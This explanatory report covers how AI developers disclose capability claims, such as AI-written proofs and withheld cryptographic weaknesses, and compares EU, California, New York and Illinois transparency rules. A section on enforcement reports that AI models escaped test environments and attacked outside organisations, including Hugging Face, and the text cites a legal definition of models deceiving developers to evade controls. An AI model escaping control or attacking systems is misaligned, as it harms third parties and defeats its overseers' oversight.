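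Lean checks the theorem stated in the code, but someone still has to compare that with the theorem in the paper. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), warns that this often takes human experts. For the 3-SAT result, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper but still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one.

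A result can be true even if its code and paper don't match. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

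A correct proof doesn't establish how capable the AI is. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were real, but Mint's *OpenAI’s Latest ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had found them in published papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. The proof checker Lean would have accepted the proofs even though the claim about GPT-5 was wrong.

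### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

To show that a model can solve an open problem, a company needs one new solution and an honest account of any human help. If the company claims that the model can do this regularly or cheaply, it also has to report the failed attempts and their cost.

OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from an unreleased model. It described the work in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Anthropic attached a short provenance statement to its 3-SAT paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The two compare as follows:

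| Detail | OpenAI, 372 problems | Anthropic, 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 4,000 problems tried | Not in the statement |
| Compute | On average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | 14 million output tokens |
| Human help | Not described in the announcement | None in finding the core algorithm; researchers helped with the presentation |
| Choice of problems | Not explained in the announcement | Not in the statement |
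| Reasoning | Ten summaries | Not in the statement |
| Formal proof | For many of the results | Yes |

The most useful figure in the table is 4,000 problems, which Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* also reports. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this isn't quite the model's success rate. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026), and it has since retracted or amended several papers.

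The number of attempts also changes the apparent time per result. If OpenAI spent three hours of ChatGPT Pro on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372. The true figure could be much higher, because a model may work longest on the problems it fails to solve. The average also doesn't show how much the times varied, since hundreds of quick results could offset a few that took weeks.

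Anthropic's figure of 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, covers the work that found the algorithm, but Anthropic doesn't say in its statement whether other runs failed. If Anthropic had made 100 attempts of that size, the search would have taken 1.4 billion tokens. Readers also can't convert Anthropic's tokens into OpenAI's hours, so both companies should give an estimated cost in dollars.

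Anthropic was clearer about human help, but "no human input" presumably doesn't count choosing the problem or wording the prompt. Most experts believed the hypothesis, so a prompt that asked for a faster algorithm would already have pointed the model in an unfashionable but correct direction. Publishing the prompt would let readers check whether it asked for one.

OpenAI has been more open about staff involvement in the past. Its *first proof submissions*, a set of attempts at research problems early in 2026, disclosed that staff had sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies and had asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after feedback from experts. Later, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explained that the system had produced the arguments, while staff had helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. A similar paragraph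 would have improved the October announcement.

Anthropic deserves credit for a blunt warning about its November proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the documentation states that "No human mathematician has checked the proof". Lean and a second, independently written checker accepted the proof, so the warning mainly concerns whether the formal theorem means what the paper claims.

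### The criticism of OpenAI

A week before the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) issued guidance for AI companies, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). For every result, the group asked them to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asked companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

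AGMAI consists of nine mathematicians and physicists who take no payment. It began when OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board and they decided to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements. The best evidence of their independence is their recommendations, the first of which is that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use.

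OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only part of it. It published ten reasoning summaries for 372 problems, and an average cost instead of the cost of each result. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) objected that OpenAI had used AGMAI for legitimacy while ignoring its central request. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Others complained about the writing. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who would have thrown one paper "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

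In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI replies that the manuscripts are best understood as raw research data, which experts can turn into scientific understanding. It has also promised better citations and exposition, and funding for workshops. It argues that testing internal models on mathematics helps it build better tools for scientists.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about style, because an ugly but correct proof in October is more useful than an elegant one a year later. But it doesn't account for the missing details. Raw research data would normally include the failed attempts and the exact procedure, and OpenAI presumably has both in its logs.

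A more serious dispute concerned OpenAI's claim, announced on 26 October, that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics. OpenAI did not release the 1,147-page manuscript. It left that decision to five physicists, whom it called shepherds, and they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it.

After about a month of controversy, the physicists published the material. They said they had not expected or asked for the claim, and had felt a duty to check it before distributing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, calls the announcement a publicity stunt and argues that the month of secrecy prevented anyone from challenging its misleading claims. He also disputes OpenAI's description of one part as a completion of the Standard Model,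 the accepted theory of particles and forces, because the construction has no Higgs field.

Woit is right about the timing. None of the five reasons for secrecy obviously applied to this manuscript. The physicists' concern was whether it was correct, which is a good reason to delay the announcement as well as the paper. There was also no attestation during that month, because the committee had seen the details but had not reached a conclusion. Checking the proof in Lean could not have settled Woit's objection, which was about what the theorem means for physics.

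### When the result itself is secret

The two companies have published some of their cryptography results but not others. In July, Anthropic explained its attacks on two encryption-related algorithms in *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, because the findings did not affect any system in use. In late November, it published four papers on lattice cryptography with Lean proofs of the main claims. Outside experts found no practical break of the standards, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

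On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

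Outsiders have some reason to believe that the weaknesses exist. Two rivals made the claim together, and US agencies had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and they probably wouldn't do that much work just for publicity.

It is much harder to tell how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that, in a joint notice, three US bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Both could be true if the danger is large but not immediate. The joint notice doesn't name an affected algorithm, so readers can't judge the danger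 for themselves.

Withholding the methods is clearly justified. Withholding the algorithm's name is less clearly justified, because attackers would learn where to look but defenders would also learn what to replace first. Defenders lose less than they might without the name, since the official advice is already to move to the new standards, which rely on different mathematics. The case for withholding the discovery dates is weaker. Publishing them would show how long the public went without a warning, although it might also help rivals guess how strong a model they need.

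The statement gives little information about what the models can do. It credits the discoveries to researchers who were "testing unreleased models", so readers can't tell whether the models did nearly all the work or merely helped. The companies could describe the models' share of the work in general terms without helping an attacker. The number of attempts and the computing cost are more sensitive here than in an ordinary benchmark report, because an adversary could use them to estimate the cost of a similar search.

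An attestation could partly make up for withheld details. Green notes that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can check whether it works. A panel of cryptographers could therefore set a new problem that ought to be impossible to solve, and the company could return the answer without revealing its method. If the weakness is still theoretical, the panel would have to read the proof instead.

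The panel should include people from outside the US government. The NSA has the expertise to check the findings, but it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness quiet. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement suggests that they are continuing. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Germany also uses much of the same encryption and has no way to question any of the parties.

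The companies could also publish a hash of their findings now. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters a word of the document. When the companies release the findings, anyone could confirm that the document is the one they had in December 2026, provided that they have not also broken the hash function. The statement gives no release date, but the companies could at least promise to review the question in mid-2027, when they expect to have moved their own systems to the new standards.

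## Promises and laws on disclosure

For years, developers reported on their tests only because they wanted to or had promised to. California has been able to fine the largest of them for a missing report since January 2026, and the European Commission gained similar powers in August. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. But these laws mostly make summaries public. The details that readers need to check a result either go to a regulator or an auditor or stay inside the company.

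### Voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The reports were to include safety evaluations and significant limitations. The promise covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to publish a report on GPT-4.1. That argument was weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was advertising as the leader on common benchmarks.

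At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to "provide public transparency" about how they implemented them. They could withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, but were to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The companies set no deadline for reporting on a new model, which is partly why British parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking its promise while Google insisted it was keeping it.

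The companies' own frameworks are a little more specific:

| Company and document | What it promises | Room it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | For major deployments, the scope of testing, the capability evaluations and the reasons for deploying | Disclosures "may be redacted or summarized where necessary" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024, revised 2026) | "Key information" about evaluation and deployment, and since 2026 a regular risk report | Sensitive details |
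| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | To "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk | Nearly everything about models below that level |

None of the three companies has promised to publish the harness, the token budget or the number of attempts. All three often publish more than they promised, but any of them can stop doing so without breaking a promise.

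### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to take extra care with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

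Signatories must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code has seven measures on it:

| Measure | What the signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Outline the model's design, training, abilities, versions and uses, and provide the system prompt |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Justify why the risks are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions that would undermine this justification |
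| 7.3 Evidence | Give the evaluation results, methods and samples, and describe the safeguards and the plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Include any available reports by outside evaluators, or explain why there were none |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Report anything that changes the risks more generally, such as a new training technique or reasoning that people find harder to read |
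| 7.6 Updates | Revise the report when its justification weakens, and normally every six months for the most capable models |
| 7.7 Delivery | Give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market |

Measure 7.3 is the most important for capability claims. It requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so a signatory cannot omit a test because the result looked bad. For each test, the signatory must explain what the tasks were, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's performance. It must also compare the scores with human baselines where they exist, and across model versions and settings. Measures 7.2 and 7.3 would fill several gaps that Reed and colleagues found in 2025 system cards, but only in a document for the AI Office.

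The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are better than hand-picked ones, but five can easily miss a common fault. If one answer in ten has a fault, such as a grading error, five samples will include at least one faulty answer only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). To reach 95%, the AI Office would need 29 samples. It can ask for more than five, and probably should for an important test. It also has to trust that the samples are random, because the signatory draws them.

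The AI Office gets the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it files an interim report immediately and the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith. The interim report needs to contain only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks while the AI Office has the company's argument that it is safe but not the test results behind that argument. The public waited about as long for OpenAI's deep research card in 2025.

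The Code also has rules for the tests themselves. Testers must try at least as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as the attackers the company is worried about could. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. A signatory must also bring in qualified outside evaluators before release unless it cannot find any or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. If researchers test a model after release and follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, which limits its power to block an unfavourable report.

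The exception for similarly safe models is narrower than the arguments developers have made in public. The new model must not score higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Google's argument for Gemini 3.5 Flash might fail this test, because Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks, which may count as relevant to cyberattacks.

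### What the EU makes public

Measure 10.2, which governs publication, is far weaker. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but signatories may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model, and the measure sets no deadline for publication.

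A signatory could therefore send the AI Office 200 pages of scores, prompts and transcripts, but publish only two paragraphs saying that it had tested for biological risk and found the risk acceptable. The Code would not clearly require it to publish more, though few large developers would publish so little, since their customers and critics expect a system card.

Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years, and the AI Office can request it. If a model later turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed, investigators could use these records to check what the developer knew at the time.

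Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

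Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs to include only the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions, so it can omit test results. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the report as summarising the model's capabilities and limitations, but the statute lists neither.

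Large developers must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they made under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control. Coding benchmark scores and hallucination rates are rarely relevant to these risks. OpenAI could have left GPT-6 Astra's hallucination result out of its reports without violating the law.

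Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. This is a good rule, but it has a large gap because the law requires only summaries. A developer can omit the harness or the number of questions without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to justify the omission.

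SB 53 settles some of the arguments about timing. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore could not postpone the report by calling a public release "experimental". xAI dated its card for Grok 4.5 five days after the launch. If the model passed the computing threshold, as seems likely, xAI needed to publish the required summaries by launch day. It may have done so elsewhere on its website, because the law does not require the summaries to be in a system card.

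Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company could therefore start using a dangerous new model the day after filing a summary and not mention it for almost three months.

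The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Violations include failing to publish a compliant report, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own safety framework. The last gives voluntary promises some force, since a company that promises in its published framework to report the scope of its testing may now face a penalty for leaving it out. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least notice.

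An outsider would find it hard to detect a false summary. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents are the people most likely to know that a reassuring summary doesn't match the test results, so SB 53 protects them if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's transparency report requirement almost word for word. Lawmakers dropped the original bill's requirement for independent audits.

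The main differences from California are in enforcement. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law and is funded by large developers. These developers must also file a "disclosure statement" with the office, but it covers their owners and contact details, not their models.

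The new office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Without waiting for a new statute, it could in principle require a developer to state the number of questions, attempts and tokens for each risk test. It could base the requirement on a published standard such as STREAM. This clause may prove the most useful in any of the state laws, though the office has to decide to use it, and a developer might challenge it in court.

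Illinois law goes further, at least as written. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to verification. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

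The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report has to describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The last requirement would be an improvement on early reports by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which disclosed nothing about conflicts. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General also gets the redacted copy.

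This audit checks whether the company followed its framework and published what the law requires. The auditor does not have to rerun any tests. A company with a poor biology test could pass if its framework allowed such a test and it summarised the results honestly.

An audit could still catch discrepancies between private and public reports. An Illinois auditor, for example, would probably have seen both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. But the auditor might well have found no violation, because the public wording about the pace of Anthropic's research was literally true and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. METR could criticise the wording because it was free to ask whether readers would get the right impression.

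Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims", so databases such as Every Eval Ever could collect them automatically. The format will help with comparisons only if developers include more than the law requires, such as the test settings.

### The laws compared

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
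|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| To the public | A high-level summary of risks and safeguards, if necessary | Basic facts, and from large developers summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | As in California | As in California but machine-readable, plus a redacted audit report |
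| To a government body or auditor | The full Model Report, with results, methods and samples | Summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California, and the auditor sees unredacted material |
| When | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | At or before deployment, and about every three months for internal use | As in California | As in California, with yearly audits from 2028 |
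| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fines possible from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Suppose a large developer tests its model on 33 private questions about biological weapons. The developer uses its own harness, takes the best of five attempts, and reports a score of 60%. The AI Office should receive the score, a description of the harness and the grading, any human baseline, and at least five samples. People in California, New York and Illinois are entitled to a summary, which might state only that the model stayed below the company's threshold and need not disclose that the score was the best of five attempts.

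If the same developer announces a record on a mathematics benchmark, the state laws generally don't require it to disclose anything about the test. The AI Office may need the result if it bears on a systemic risk, but the public has no clear right to know the method. OpenAI's disclosure of its two settings for ARC-AGI-3 would probably remain voluntary under all four laws.

The fines differ even more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue. No company of that size would delay an important launch to avoid such a fine, though it might delay one to avoid the lawsuit and bad publicity.

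### Enforcement so far

The most prominent cases are about AI agents that escaped from tests rather than about missing test details. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during Anthropic's own tests.

KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests for information and had received the replies by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests.

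The legal dispute also matters for disclosure because it is partly about when the AI Act starts to apply. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a company could use a powerful model internally for months before it owed the AI Office any report. Even under the Commission's broader reading, the rules would apply to such a model only after something had gone wrong.

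California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that he accuses it of misleading and endangering the public, and of creating a public nuisance in violation of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law is much older than SB 53 and covers far more than catastrophic risk. If it also covers misleading claims about a model's abilities, it could matter more for ordinary benchmark scores than the new transparency laws do. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

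It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. A "critical safety incident" must involve a death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack seems to have caused no injuries, so whether OpenAI had to report it may depend on whether its models deceived it. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not the model deceived anyone.

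### Whether the duties should be stronger

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislators used nearly the same words. Their laws do more to make reporting consistent than to make it detailed, because every large developer must now publish something on release day, but what it publishes can be vague.

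The best argument for requiring more disclosure is that large developers already have the information. A company that signed the EU Code has to describe its elicitation, scoring and human baselines for the AI Office. Publishing the harmless parts, such as the number of questions and attempts, would take little extra work. A company that considered even those dangerous could redact them and explain why.

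Opponents can reply that the science is changing too quickly for fixed rules. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to report contamination checks but not the token budget, which now matters a great deal for some tests. This is a good reason to keep a detailed list out of a statute. It is a weaker objection to New York's approach, where an office can change the list, or to a rule requiring developers to follow a recognised standard or explain why they did not.

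Liability could also make reports worse, because lawyers can quote a safety team's candid doubts against the company. The good-faith exception in the state laws helps, but a cautious legal department may still prefer a few bland sentences. Requiring specific facts, such as how many questions the company asked, would reduce this problem because a company cannot state them vaguely.

The cost to small companies is less of a concern, since the state laws reserve their main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the EU Code lets smaller firms write shorter reports. Regulators' possible lack of expertise is a more serious problem. In California, confidential summaries go to an emergency-services office, and in New York they go to a financial regulator. Neither is an obvious place to find people who can judge the quality of a cyber evaluation. Longer reports will achieve little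 if nobody qualified reads them, which is an argument for publishing as much as possible.

Politics has also limited the laws. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill much broader than SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" by comparison. In Europe, stricter enforcement risks a conflict with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

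### Federal proposals

No federal law requires developers to publish evaluation results. In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. Bonta has also opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected one, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

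Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a far stricter system in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. As under the EU Code, developers would give most of the detail to the government rather than the public. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

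The three state laws have created a de facto national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues, because developers release the same models nationwide. Congress could override these laws, and SB 53 explicitly gives way where federal law pre-empts it. Without pre-emption, California and New York would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule for incident reports, but not for transparency reports. Illinois will accept a federal system as a substitute only if it also includes independent audits.
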